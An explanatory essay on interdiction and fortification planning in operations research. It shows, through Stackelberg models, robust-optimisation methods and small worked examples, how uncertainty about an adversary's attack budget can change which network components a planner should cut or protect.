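# Interdiction planning when the adversary's budget is uncertain: when robust and standard plans choose different targets

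## What is interdiction planning, and what is uncertain about the adversary?

Interdiction planning is a branch of operations research, with roots in military logistics, that deals with attacks on systems such as railways, power grids and supply chains. Interdiction means disabling parts of a system to reduce what its user can do with it. Fortification means protecting parts in advance so that an attacker cannot disable them. Either way, the planner has limited resources and can choose only a few targets, meaning the components to attack or protect.

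The adversary then responds, and how much harm he does depends partly on his budget. Most models treat this budget as a known number. In practice it is often a guess, and a planner who guesses wrong may choose the wrong targets.

### One side moves, the other answers

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game. The leader commits to a plan, and the follower sees it and responds as well as he can. The leader knows this, so she judges each plan by its result after the follower's best response.

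Interdiction planning takes two forms. In the first, an interdictor cuts links in a network, and the adversary, who uses the network, reroutes his traffic or repairs the damage. To predict that reaction, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, take the optimisation problem that the network's operator solves on an ordinary day and solve it again without the lost components. The adversary's budget might be the number of trains or repair crews he has.

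In the second form, a defender protects some sites, an attacker strikes some of the others, and the people who depend on the system use what is left. The adversary here is the attacker, and his budget is usually the number of strikes he can make.

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) call the first form an "attacker-defender model" in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, though they admit that the "defender" only operates the system and does not defend it. The name stuck because civil planners solve the attacker's problem on their own infrastructure to find its weak points.

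These games assume a very capable opponent. In the attacker-defender version, Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has a perfect model of how the system's operator will respond and exploits it fully. They call this assumption strong but prudent, because an attacker with a poor map or a botched plan does no more damage than the model predicts. That seems right for knowledge and skill, but it doesn't carry over to resources, because an attacker with more teams than the model allows may well do more damage than it predicts.

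### Notation

*Analysis of Facility Protection Strategies Against Uncertain Numbers of Attacks* (Liberatore, Scaparra and Daskin, 2008) provides convenient notation. The plan z is a list with a 1 for each component the planner selects and a 0 for every other component. She can select at most Q components, and the adversary's budget is r. W_r(z) is the planner's loss when she chooses z and an adversary with budget r makes his best response.

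They use these symbols for fortification, but the symbols also work for interdiction. In that case, z lists the links to cut, r might be the number of trains the user has, and W_r(z) is the traffic the user can still get through, which the interdictor wants to keep low.

Computing W_r(z) for a single plan z means solving the adversary's whole problem: finding the response within budget r that is worst for the planner. She can compare plans only after this is done for each one. If she is sure of r, she picks the z with the smallest W_r(z), which is the nominal plan for that budget. A hedged plan is any plan chosen by considering more than one value of r.

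### The facility problem

The standard test case has a set of customers and p facilities, such as warehouses or ambulance stations. Its layout comes from the p-median problem, which asks where to put p facilities to minimize the total distance between customers and their nearest facility. Each customer uses the nearest open site, and sites have no capacity limit. Service is worse when the demand-weighted distance is greater. This is each customer's demand multiplied by the distance to the site that serves them, summed over all customers.

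Now the defender protects Q sites and the attacker removes r of the others. Customers who have lost their site go to the nearest survivor. With a_i for the demand of customer i and d_ij for the distance from customer i to site j, the loss is

W_r(z) = max over I of Σ_i a_i · min{ d_ij : j not in I },

where I runs over all sets of r unprotected sites. The minimum is the customers' behaviour and the maximum is the attacker's. The defender then chooses z to make the whole expression small. So the game has three moves, though the last is mechanical.

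Church and Scaparra (2005), in *Protecting Critical Assets*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Four towns each have one unit of demand and their own facility, so the cost starts at zero. The defender can protect two sites, and the attacker will destroy the other two. With no protection, the attacker's best strike destroys sites 1 and 3 and raises the cost to 10. Protecting sites 1 and 2 leaves 3 and 4 to be destroyed, and the cost is 4. Protecting 1 and 3, the natural reaction to the original strike, leaves 2 and 4 to be destroyed, and the cost is 9. In the notation above, W_2 is 4 for the plan {1, 2} and 9 for the plan {1, 3}.

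The distances explain this. Sites 1 and 3 are close substitutes for each other, and so are 2 and 4. Losing one site from each pair does little harm, but losing both sites in a pair forces two towns to travel a long way, so the defender should keep one site in each pair.

Church and Scaparra also prove that, for any number of sites, a plan can lower the worst loss only if it protects at least one of the sites in the attacker's best strike on the undefended system. Otherwise the attacker can still carry out that strike. Protecting one of these sites may be enough, and protecting all of them can waste resources.

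Something similar happens in a power grid. Brown and colleagues modelled a standard test network in which an attacker can cut four lines and a defender can protect eight. With no defence, the best attack costs $915,023 an hour in unmet demand. The best defence covers only two of the four lines in that attack and reduces the worst case to $421,028 an hour. When they required the plan to cover all four and chose the other four protected lines optimally, the worst case was $538,192 an hour, almost 28 per cent higher.

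How much fortification helps varies a good deal. In Church and Scaparra's five-facility example on a 55-node data set, the weighted distance is about 2,950 before any attack. The worst two-site attack raises it to 6,125, but only to 4,073 if two sites are protected beforehand. In a fifteen-facility case based on London, Ontario, with four attacks, protecting one site cuts the worst-case distance by about 8,000, from roughly 254,600. Protecting two sites cuts it by a further 23,500, nearly three times the first reduction, because the two sites complement each other.

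This is why researchers are wary of ranking components one by one. As Alderson and colleagues point out, losing a component may do no harm while a backup exists but be catastrophic if the backup is lost too. Importance therefore has to be judged for sets of components, and which sets the adversary can attack depends on r.

### From railway links to protected sites

Liberatore and colleagues trace interdiction models to 1964 and the work of Richard Wollmer, then at Berkeley. In *Removing Arcs from a Network*, Wollmer (1964) considers a network of arcs, each with a limited capacity, through which somebody sends as much as possible from a source to a destination. The problem is to find the n arcs whose removal would reduce that maximum flow the most. The uses he mentions are peaceful: working out how sensitive a road system is to repairs and accidents, and perhaps where to build new roads.

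Wollmer's method rests on the theorem that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, where a cut is a set of arcs that separates source from destination. For a large class of networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, each cut corresponds to a route through a second network, the dual, whose lengths are the capacities of the original arcs. Choosing which n arcs to remove then amounts to choosing which n lengths in the dual to set to zero so that the shortest route becomes as short as possible, and Wollmer gave an algorithm for this.

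In this model, n is the planner's limit, written as Q above. The user has no budget and sends as much as the network can carry.

An earlier memorandum, Wollmer's *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (1963), is closer to the present question. Writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, Wollmer found that the best single link to attack depends on how many trains the enemy has. If the enemy has unlimited trains, the track limits his traffic, and the interdictor should attack the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains the system can carry. If he is short of trains, the interdictor should attack the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes, since a train on a detour delivers less often. The memorandum gives a separate algorithm for each case, so a planner has to know which case applies to choose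 between them.

Later in the decade, Wollmer (1968), in *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks*, modeled the full sequential game, in which the planner deploys forces to stop infiltrators who know the deployment and choose the path with the best chance of getting through. Wollmer (1970), in *Algorithms for Targeting Strikes in a Lines-of-Communication Network*, extended the network user's goals from maximum flow to include flow at minimum cost.

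Work on protection picked up after the attacks of September 2001. Church and two colleagues posed the facility version of interdiction in 2004, and Church and Scaparra added fortification a year later. Scaparra and Church (2006), in *A bilevel mixed integer program for critical infrastructure protection planning*, wrote the problem explicitly as a leader-follower game, with the attacker's problem nested inside the defender's. All of these models fix r, the number of attacks, in advance. Liberatore and colleagues relaxed that assumption by giving each possible number of attacks, from 1 to a maximum R, its own probability. Roboredo, Pessoa and Aizemberg (2019), in *An Exact Approach for the R-Interdiction Median Problem with Fortification*, list this as one of several variants, alongside models with partial damage, recovery times and spending limits on protection, but their own algorithm assumes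 a known r.

### Why the budget is hard to know

Large coordinated attacks are rare, so planners have little data to estimate from. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, contrast military planners, who have long experience in judging what an enemy is likely to do, with homeland-security planners, who have almost none. They advise planning for what is possible. Liberatore and colleagues ran their tests under two opposite assumptions, that larger attacks are more likely and that smaller ones are. They thought the second was closer to how terrorists usually behave.

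The adversary also has good reason to hide his strength, and no public source lists the number of attack squads. He can learn much more about his targets. Pipelines and substations stand in the open, and Brown and colleagues report that public sources often contain everything needed to plan a devastating attack on them.

Surprise can also make a large difference. Brown and colleagues illustrate this from the defender's side with a model of the US border at Yuma, Arizona. The chance of detecting an infiltrator was 0.11 with the best package of visible patrols, sensors and checkpoints that they tried, and 0.6 with one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks. They expected infiltrators to learn about the hidden measures eventually, because that game repeats. An attacker who plans to strike only once, with more teams than anyone expects, doesn't need the surprise to last.

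Uncertainty about r is easily confused with other kinds of uncertainty. *Power system resilience through defender-attacker-defender models with uncertainty* (Oster, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) sorts the uncertainties in power-grid models into those about the system's operation, the attacker and the defender. *Mixed-Integer Optimization Techniques for Robust Bilevel Problems with Here-and-Now Followers* (Beck, 2025) makes a more abstract distinction between data uncertainty, where the numbers in the problem are unreliable, and decision uncertainty, where one player may misread the other's move or respond to it suboptimally.

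An unknown budget is data uncertainty in Beck's division, because r is a number in the adversary's constraints. But an unknown arc capacity or shipping cost affects how much damage a given response does, while a larger r gives the adversary responses he did not have before. The followers in Beck's dissertation also have to decide before the uncertain numbers become known, whereas an attacker presumably knows how many teams he has, so only the planner is uncertain about the budget.

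Uncertainty about whether attacks will succeed is a separate matter, although it also makes the number of lost sites unpredictable. An attacker who sends five teams and expects some to fail has to choose sites without knowing which of them he will destroy. He is easier to defend against than an attacker who can count on five successes and so picks the five sites whose joint loss is worst.

When the attack budget is uncertain, Brown and colleagues suggest in their tutorial that planners solve the model over a range of budgets and use the results to guide improvements. Their later article gives an example for the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a network of storage sites, pumps and pipelines. With no defence, two hits, one on each storage site, reduce output to zero. With a critical backbone protected, the attacker needs at least seven hits to push output below half.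 With a ten-mile security zone around each storage site, three-quarters of the capacity survives any number of attacks.

A planner who could take that last option would have little need to know r. Most planners have a fixed Q and can't, so a sweep leaves them with a table of losses and a decision still to make. If one list of targets has the smallest loss for every value of r, doubt about r changes the forecast but not the plan. If different lists are best for different values of r, as in the railway memorandum of 1963, the planner has to choose between them without knowing r. For models that require a single value of r, Brown and colleagues suggest a deliberately high one, such as ten simultaneous strikes on the substations of a region. The resulting plan guards against ten strikes, but the planner might protect different substations if she expected three.

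## Why does planning for the worst budget usually mean planning for the largest one?

A planner who can't say how likely each budget is can still ask which plan leaves her least badly off if things go as badly as they can. She lists the budgets she considers possible, finds the largest loss each plan could bring under any of them, and picks the plan for which that loss is smallest. In symbols, she solves

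min over z of max over r of W_r(z).

In most interdiction and fortification models, the inner maximum always occurs at the largest budget r, so the worst-case plan is the nominal plan for that budget.

### The proof

For a fixed plan z, let A_r(z) be the set of responses the adversary can afford with budget r, and let W_r(z) be the largest loss he can cause with any of them. If he may leave money unspent, A_{r+1}(z) contains A_r(z). Adding responses can't lower the maximum loss, so W_r(z) ≤ W_{r+1}(z).

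Let R be the largest budget the planner considers possible. For every plan z, the largest loss over all the possible budgets is W_R(z). Minimising the largest loss therefore means minimising W_R(z), which the nominal plan for R does by definition.

In Liberatore and colleagues' model, the attacker must remove exactly r sites. A larger budget still does at least as much harm as a smaller one, because losing another site never helps the customers. If the attacker adds any other unprotected site to the worst strike on r sites, every customer picks the nearest open site from a shorter list, so no distance falls. (This assumes that another unprotected site exists and that at least one site stays open.) The result can fail on congested roads where drivers each choose their own fastest route, because closing a road can occasionally speed everybody up (Braess's paradox). An attacker who had to close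 exactly three roads might then do less harm than one who had to close exactly two, though few real attackers have to close an exact number.

The same argument applies to interdiction. A railway can leave spare trains in the depot, so adding trains never reduces the traffic that gets through. If the planner in Wollmer's 1963 memorandum can't rule out a fleet large enough to fill the tracks, worst-case planning means using the algorithm for unlimited trains, even if she thinks a shortage is far more likely.

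### Dependence on the upper limit

Only R, the largest number of attacks considered possible, enters the final problem. A planner who thinks that anything from one to five attacks is possible gets the same plan as one who is sure of five. Learning that the most likely number has dropped from four to two doesn't change the plan unless it also rules out five. Raising the limit from five to six may change the plan, but planners usually have the least evidence about this limit, because the largest attack anyone could mount may never have happened.

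So the planner still has to guess the largest budget the adversary might have, which is the end of the range she knows least about. Planning for ten simultaneous strikes, as Brown and colleagues advise, amounts to worst-case planning with R = 10.

The facility problem at least has a natural ceiling. With p sites and Q of them protected, no attacker can remove more than p − Q. If R is that high, he destroys everything unprotected and has no choice left to make, so the loss is

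W_R(z) = Σ_i a_i · min{ d_ij : j protected }.

The worst-case plan then protects the Q existing sites that would serve customers best if they were the only ones left. Church and Scaparra's four-town example is one such case. This is reasonable with four sites, but with fifteen sites and two protected, it means planning for thirteen successful strikes.

Two plans may also tie at R but differ at smaller budgets. The worst-case criterion ranks them equally, so the planner loses nothing by choosing the one that does better against a smaller attack.

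Dropping the smaller budgets can leave the planner with one problem instead of five, but this saves less computing than one might hope because the remaining problem is the largest. Liberatore and colleagues' formulation lists every possible strike. With 20 sites and up to five attacks, there are 21,699 strikes to list, and 15,504 of them hit exactly five sites.

How much the choice of upper limit matters depends on the system. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, study planning problems in which costs may stray from their usual values and nobody knows how far. Larger ranges contain smaller ones, so planning for the worst again means planning for the largest range. Instead of fixing a range, they compute a shortlist that includes a best plan for every range. The worst-case cost of a plan x is

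f₁(x) + λ · f₂(x),

where f₁ is its usual cost, f₂ is its exposure to error and λ is the size of the range.

If each cost can rise in proportion to its usual value, a plan's exposure is proportional to its usual cost, so the same plan is best for every λ and the planner needs no upper limit. If every cost can rise by the same amount, the exposure is the number of components the plan uses. Suppose one route has five roads and a usual cost of 10, and another has two roads and a usual cost of 12. Their worst-case costs are 10 + 5λ and 12 + 2λ, so the second route is better once λ exceeds two-thirds. With n components, the shortlist in this case has at most n plans. If each cost can rise at its own rate, the shortlist can be very long. For shortest routes, its length in some networks grows faster than any power of the number of nodes.

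*Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) instead looks for a single plan whose worst-case performance is good on average over all sizes of the uncertainty set, so the largest size has less influence on the choice. But an average needs weights, and choosing them is close to assigning probabilities to the sizes.

### When no budget is the largest

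The proof assumes that the adversary's aims are directly opposed to the planner's and that he responds optimally. An attacker with different aims might do the planner less harm with a larger budget. An attacker who plans badly could do less damage with six teams than with five, if having the sixth leads him to choose a worse plan. W_R(z) is still an upper bound on the loss he can cause, but the interdiction plan with the lowest bound may not be the best one against him.

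The interdictor's best response can be hard to compute. *Protection of Flows Under Targeted Attacks* (Matuschke, McCormick and colleagues, 2016) discusses earlier models in which someone routes a flow through a network and an interdictor then removes a given number of arcs. Finding the best arcs to remove for a given flow is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The planner then has the same difficulty computing W_r(z). If she uses an approximate method, her computed losses may fall as r grows, even though the true losses can't. If they do fall, she knows that at least one of the computed losses is wrong.

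The proof also requires budgets that can be ranked from smallest to largest, which isn't possible when the adversary may have different kinds of resource. Suppose he has either one cyber unit or one physical unit, and the planner doesn't know which. She can protect site X, which stops the cyber attack, site Y, which stops the physical attack, or a reserve site M, which reduces the damage from either.

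| Site protected | Loss if he has a cyber unit | Loss if he has a physical unit | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The worst-case plan is M, which is best for neither budget, so a planner who found the nominal plan for each budget and then chose between the two would never consider it. The proof fails here because neither kind of unit lets the adversary do everything that the other does. Compared with a nominal plan, M leaves the planner 6 worse off if she would have guessed the right unit and 4 better off if she would have guessed the wrong one, so she has to care a lot about the worst case to want it.

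One repair is to plan for an adversary who has both units. That budget covers the other two, so the proof works again and the loss she computes is an upper bound. But she can still choose the wrong plan. Suppose both attacks together cause a loss of 12 if she protects M and 10 if she protects X or Y. She would then protect X or Y. If he has only one unit, she may lose 10, when protecting M would have kept the loss to 6.

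More generally, she can rule out any budget that another possible budget matches or exceeds in every resource. She then plans for the budget that is left, or has to weigh them against each other if several are left.

The largest budget is still the worst when targets cost different amounts to attack, as long as the adversary pays for everything out of one budget. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (Goerigk and Khosravi, 2023) gives an example in which the planner buys items and needs at least one of them to survive. Four items cost her 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buy, and cost the adversary 3, 7, 4 and 10 to destroy. If his budget is 10, she can buy the first and last items for 7, because destroying both would cost him 13. If his budget is 9, she can buy the first two for only 5, because destroying both would cost him 10. Any purchase that survives a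 budget of 10 also survives a budget of 9, so if she can't rule out 10, she plans for it and pays the extra 2.

Uncertainty about the network itself is more like the cyber and physical case. In *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026) generated many possible drug-trafficking networks for Central America, all roughly consistent with the partial data on regional flows. They looked for one set of locations to block that would minimise the largest remaining flow across all of these networks. The best locations varied substantially between networks, and no single network could represent the rest, so they had to include the whole collection in the problem. The robust set was still close to the best possible in every network that fitted the data well. The table above shows that this needn't happen, though its example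 was built to make hedging look bad.

### The Bertsimas–Sim method

In robust optimisation, the planner prepares for the worst case within a set of possible data, usually without assigning probabilities. If every uncertain number can take its worst value at once, the planner must prepare for that, which may be far too cautious. In two papers from 2003 and 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim instead assume that at most Γ (gamma) of the numbers turn out badly, without specifying which ones.

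The worst case for a given plan is then easy to find, because it is the usual cost plus the Γ largest possible cost increases among the components the plan uses. Suppose route A has two roads that usually take 5 minutes each but can each take 8 minutes longer. Route B has four roads that usually take 3 minutes each but can each take 3 minutes longer. With Γ = 0, A takes 10 minutes and B takes 12. With Γ = 1 the worst cases are 18 and 15, and with Γ = 2 they are 26 and 18. So the planner chooses A if she expects no delays and B if even one road may be delayed.

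Matuschke and colleagues describe robust optimisation as a game in which the planner moves first and an adversary then picks the worst scenario he can. In this game, Γ is the adversary's budget, the number of costs he can raise. The monotonicity proof applies unchanged, because an adversary who can raise three costs can also raise only two. A planner who is unsure of Γ and wants to minimise her worst loss therefore plans for the largest Γ she considers possible. The method excludes the case in which every cost rises at once, but she still has to set an upper limit.

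Part of the method's appeal is that it is cheap to compute. For a plan x made of yes-or-no choices, with usual costs c_i and possible rises δ_i, the worst-case cost equals

min over θ ≥ 0 of [ Γθ + Σ_i (c_i + max{0, δ_i − θ}) · x_i ].

For a fixed θ, this is an ordinary planning problem with adjusted costs. The planner only needs to try zero and each δ_i as values of θ, so they solve at most n + 1 ordinary problems and keep the best answer. This shortcut depends on every attack costing the same. Goerigk and Khosravi prove that when attack costs differ, as in the four-item example, the planner's problem becomes NP-hard even though the adversary's remains easy.

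### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim called their 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*, after what the planner gives up, when nothing goes wrong, in return for protection. In the example of the two routes the price is 2 minutes. It is close to the price of hedging in interdiction, but the starting point differs. Their comparison is with Γ = 0, where there is no adversary at all. An interdiction planner usually expects some attack already. If she assumes a budget of r₀ and hedges by planning for R, the price is

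W_{r₀}(z_R) − W_{r₀}(z_{r₀}),

where z_r is the nominal plan for budget r.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) illustrates a drawback and a benefit of robust planning with an investment example. It compares an exact probabilistic method with three robust ones for spreading money over ten risky assets, using 300 monthly returns. When the return data were exactly right, the robust method based on Γ was typically too cautious. Random changes of up to 1 per cent in every return raised the chance of losing money under the exact solutions by as much as 5 to 6 per cent, but left the Γ method's results essentially unchanged. Those results stayed relatively stable even with changes of up to 5 per cent.

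These errors were random, and random errors partly cancel out. Bertsimas and Sim used this to show that a modest Γ can give a lot of protection. If n uncertain numbers vary independently, and each is equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of exceeding the planned worst case is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With 100 numbers, a planner who prepares for 30 of them to take their worst values (Γ = 30) has at most about a 1 per cent chance of facing something worse than planned.

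None of this applies to a deliberate opponent. He chooses which components to hit, so the failures aren't independent, and he never errs in the planner's favour. If she plans for 30 strikes and he has 35, he will cause more than the planned loss whenever the extra five can do further harm. She needs to know how likely he is to have more than 30, and the formula doesn't give that probability.

The guarantee that does carry over doesn't depend on probabilities. As long as the adversary can make at most Γ strikes, the loss won't exceed the planned figure. Bertsimas and colleagues note that robust optimisation may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty isn't random, and a hidden budget seems a fair example. A model can also treat random and non-random uncertainty separately. In *Mitigating Interdiction Risk with Fortification*, customers' demands are random, but the interdictor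 deliberately causes the largest shortfall his constraints allow.

### Γ in later interdiction models

Γ has a different meaning in some newer work on interdiction. In *Exact methods for discrete Γ-robust interdiction problems*, Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2023) study a follower who is unsure of his own data and guards against at most Γ errors in it, so a larger Γ means a more cautious follower. Their test case is knapsack interdiction, in which the leader removes some items and the follower packs the most valuable selection of the rest that fits within a weight limit. The weight limit is the follower's budget, and they treat it as known.

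This reverses the effect of a larger Γ. A follower with a larger Γ guards against more errors, so he can count on less value from his knapsack. The leader in this model wants to keep that value low, so a larger Γ never hurts her. If she were unsure how cautious he was, planning for the worst would mean planning for the smallest Γ. Anyone who uses one of these models to represent an uncertain attack budget needs to check whether Γ is the leader's or the follower's.

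The cyber and physical table also illustrates a difficulty in computing Γ-robust interdiction plans. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for Γ-Robust Min-Max Problems* (Beck, 2026) splits the cautious follower's problem into several ordinary ones, and the leader's loss is the largest of their values. As with the two kinds of unit, no single problem is the worst for every plan. Beck's heuristic finds the best plan for each problem separately, tests these plans against all the problems, and keeps the one with the smallest worst loss. The separate solutions also give a lower bound on the loss, so the chosen plan is optimal if it reaches that bound. In the table, the heuristic would consider only X and Y, miss M, and return a plan with a worst loss of 10 and a lower bound of 0.

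That almost never happened in Beck's tests. On 560 instances of knapsack interdiction, the better version of the heuristic proved its plan optimal in 554, compared with 524 for the exact method. So in nearly every instance, a plan that was best for one of the separate problems was also best in the worst case. This is encouraging for planners who hope to avoid searching for compromise plans like M, but the separate problems came from errors in the follower's data, and results may be less favorable with different kinds of attack resource.

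Another recent approach, in *Robust Network Enhancement* (Rezaei and Wei, 2026), deliberately brings back a single worst case. The paper studies upgrading network components whose costs and benefits are uncertain. One version of the problem is equivalent to interdiction, because the planner makes parts of a network costlier to use so that even the adversary's cheapest route costs at least a target amount. The paper replaces the set of possible values with a box, in which each value varies within its own limits regardless of the others. All the values can then be at their worst together, so the planner only has to consider that case.

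This is the same fix as giving the adversary both a cyber unit and a physical unit, and it is overcautious for the same reason, but Rezaei and Wei bound how overcautious it is. If no value can vary by more than 20 per cent, using the box is no more cautious than raising the target by 20 per cent. In their tests on spanning trees, which are networks that connect every point without loops, the box gave plans close in quality to the exact ones and took less time to compute.

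## When does a larger budget call for different targets?

In the simplest model of fortification, the same targets are best for every adversary budget r. Dropping any one of the model's assumptions can make the best targets depend on r.

### A model in which the budget doesn't matter

Suppose that a defender again protects any Q sites and an attacker destroys r of the others, but that the loss from a strike is now the sum of the values of the sites it destroys. Suppose also that every site costs the attacker the same to destroy, and that an attack on a protected site achieves nothing.

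The best plan is then to protect the Q most valuable sites, whatever r is. If a plan protects a site j but not a more valuable site i, moving the protection from j to i can't increase W_r. After the move, the attacker can hit j but not i. For any strike that includes j, he could have done more damage before the move by hitting i instead, and any strike without j was already open to him. Repeating this exchange turns any plan into the one that protects the Q most valuable sites, without ever increasing W_r, so no plan beats that one. This holds for every budget because no step depends on r.

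If the sites are worth 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1 and the defender can protect two of them (Q = 2), she protects the sites worth 9 and 7. She then loses 4 to one attack, 6 to two and 7 to three. The same plan is best in all three cases, so hedging against an uncertain budget neither raises nor lowers her losses.

Brown and colleagues describe a model of this kind, in which terrorists send b teams to attack b of a city's subway stations and the authorities have m teams to guard stations. A guarded station is invulnerable. The value of b comes from intelligence reports. The authorities should guard the m most valuable stations whatever b is, so they need b only to predict the damage.

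The same proof covers some interdiction problems. Suppose a smuggler can choose among several border crossings, each with a fixed capacity, and has enough drivers to use r of them. A planner who can close Q crossings should close the Q with the largest capacities, whatever the value of r.

The proof requires only that replacing j with i never makes a strike less damaging or more expensive. If the sites can be ranked so that this holds for every pair, protecting the top Q is best for every budget. For example, public alarm might grow much faster than physical damage, making large attacks far worse than small ones. The defender would still protect the same sites, because a strike that does more total damage would still cause more alarm.

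### Backups and overlaps

The ranking fails when sites back each other up, because how much a site matters then depends on what else the attacker destroys. Suppose destroying site A causes a loss of 20 and destroying site C causes a loss of 5. Sites B1 and B2 back each other up, so destroying one causes no loss, but destroying both causes a loss of 30. The defender can protect one site.

| Site protected | Loss from one attack | Loss from two attacks |
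|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 |
| B1 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 30 |

Against one attack, the defender should protect A. The attacker's best option is then to destroy C, because destroying only one of B1 and B2 achieves nothing. Against two attacks, protecting A lets him destroy both B1 and B2, so she should protect either B1 or B2 and accept the loss of A and C.

If one attack comes, hedging by protecting B1 instead of A raises the loss by 15, from 5 to 20. If two come, it lowers the loss by only 5, from 30 to 25. Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks two attacks are more than three times as likely as one. With a third attack, the reduction would grow to 10, because the attacker could add C to the pair if she had protected A.

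The trade-off changes if the defender can protect two sites. Protecting A and C is best against one attack and prevents all loss, but a second attack would then cause a loss of 30. Protecting A and B1 limits the loss to 5 however many attacks come. Hedging therefore adds 5 to the loss if there is one attack and reduces it by 25 if there are two. If she can protect three sites, she doesn't have to choose between the two aims, because protecting A, B1 and C prevents all loss for every attack budget. In the same system, hedging can therefore require a large sacrifice, a small one or none, depending on how many sites the defender can protect.

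Protecting backups matters once the attacker can destroy a component and all its backups. If a system can survive any single failure, a planner who assumes only one attack will see no disaster to prevent and may protect components whose loss would only be inconvenient.

The best targets can also change when attacks together cause less loss than the sum of what each would cause alone. Suppose two districts each have a substation that serves 9 customers. A third station supplies equipment that 5 of the customers in each district need, so losing it cuts off 10. The defender can protect one of the three. If she protects the shared station, one attack cuts off 9 customers and two cut off 18. If she protects a district substation, one attack cuts off 10 and two cut off 14, because 5 customers depend on both of the unprotected stations. So she should protect the shared station against one attack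 and a district substation against two. If she hedges by protecting a district substation, she loses 1 more customer than necessary if there is one attack, but saves 4 if there are two.

### Unequal costs

Now suppose losses add up but targets cost different amounts to attack. Site X is worth 10 and costs the attacker 2 to destroy, site Y is worth 6 and costs him 1, and the defender can protect one of them. With a budget of 1 he can't afford X, so protecting Y prevents all loss, while protecting X leaves a loss of 6. With a budget of 2 he can destroy X, so protecting Y leaves a loss of 10, while protecting X leaves a loss of 6. The defender should therefore protect Y against the smaller budget and X against the larger one. If she protects X as a hedge against the larger budget, she loses 6 more than she would by protecting Y if the budget turns out to be 1, and 4 less if it turns out to be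 2.

When costs are unequal, a larger budget can change the best targets only if some site costs more to attack than a less valuable one. That is probably common, since owners tend to guard what they value. If the more valuable of two sites costs no more to attack, protecting it is still the better choice, by the exchange argument.

Backups and unequal costs are closely related, because the attacker can treat B1 and B2 as one target that is worth 30 and takes two attacks. Alderson and colleagues use this approach in a model of a fuel network, where some locations have two parallel connections and cutting both counts as two attacks.

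The defender's choice depends on the cost of protecting each site, which the simple model also assumed was equal across sites when it let her protect any Q of them. Suppose she has 2 units to spend. A site worth 10 costs 2 units to protect, and two sites worth 9 each cost 1 unit each. Protecting the large site leaves a loss of 9 from one attack and 18 from two. Protecting the two smaller sites leaves a loss of 10 in either case. She should protect the large site if she expects one attack, but protecting the smaller sites instead would increase her loss by only 1 in that case and reduce it by 8 if there were two attacks.

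### Partial protection

Protection is often incomplete, and a defender may be able to spread it over several sites. Suppose two sites, worth 10 and 6, share one unit of defence, and the loss from an attack on either site falls in proportion to its share. If the first site gets a share x, an attack on it causes a loss of 10(1 − x), and an attack on the second causes a loss of 6x.

A single attacker hits whichever site costs the defender more. She does best to make the two losses equal:

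10(1 − x) = 6x, which gives x = 0.625.

Either attack then causes a loss of 3.75. Two attackers hit both sites, so she no longer needs to consider which site an attacker would prefer. The total loss is 10(1 − x) + 6x = 10 − 4x, which is smallest when x = 1. So the best split is (0.625, 0.375) against one attack and (1, 0) against two.

If she assumes one attack but concentrates everything on the first site, she loses 6 instead of 3.75, a price of 2.25. If two attacks come, she loses 6 instead of 7.5, a gain of 1.5. She can also choose anything in between. Each extra tenth of a unit that she moves to the first site costs her 0.6 against one attack and saves her 0.4 against two. (The shares could also be the chances of guarding each site on a given day, if she decides at random.)

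If she had to protect one site completely instead of dividing the defence, she would choose the first in both cases and lose 6. Being able to divide the defence therefore helps her against one attack, but it also makes her best choice depend on how many attacks to expect.

Incomplete protection can have the same effect even if the defender can't divide it. In the more general version of their subway model, Brown and colleagues let protection reduce the value of each target by a different amount. Suppose a guard halves the loss at a site worth 10 but prevents all loss at a site worth 6. Guarding the first site leaves a loss of 6 from one attack and 11 from two. Guarding the second leaves a loss of 10 in either case. So it is better to guard the first site against one attack and the second against two.

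### The Soviet railways

These examples are small enough to arrange by hand. Harris and Ross studied a real network, the Soviet railway system, for the US Air Force in a secret RAND memorandum, *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (1955). They divided the system into districts and recorded how many thousand tons of freight could pass between neighbouring ones on the way to Europe. According to a history of the subject by Schrijver, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, who developed much of the theory of maximum flow, mentioned the memorandum as their motivation. Wollmer's search for the most vital link in a railway came eight years after the memorandum.

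An interdictor who wants to stop this freight has to solve a separate problem for each number of links she can cut. The solutions are below, with each link named by the two districts it joins.

| Links cut | Flow left (thousand tons) | Best links to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | none |
| 1 | 127 | 35–40 |
| 2 | 97 | the above and 34–39 |
| 3 | 73 | the above and 37–45 |
| 4 | 49 | the above and 36–41 |
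| 5 | 32 | the above and 35–39 |
| 6 | 15 | 34–39, 34–35, 22–35, 23–35, 24–36, 26–38 |
| 7 | 0 | the five links of the five-link attack, with 35–41 and 38–46 |

Up to five links, each best set contains all the smaller best sets, so an interdictor could start with 35–40 and work down the list without having to reverse a choice. The six-link attack keeps only link 34–39 from the previous five. It cuts the links from district 35 to districts 22, 23 and 34 instead of those to districts 39 and 40. The seven-link attack includes all of the original five again.

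The fifth and sixth links each reduce the flow by 17,000 tons, although nearly all the targets have changed. A planner who looked only at a graph of the losses would see a fairly smooth curve and miss the change in targets.

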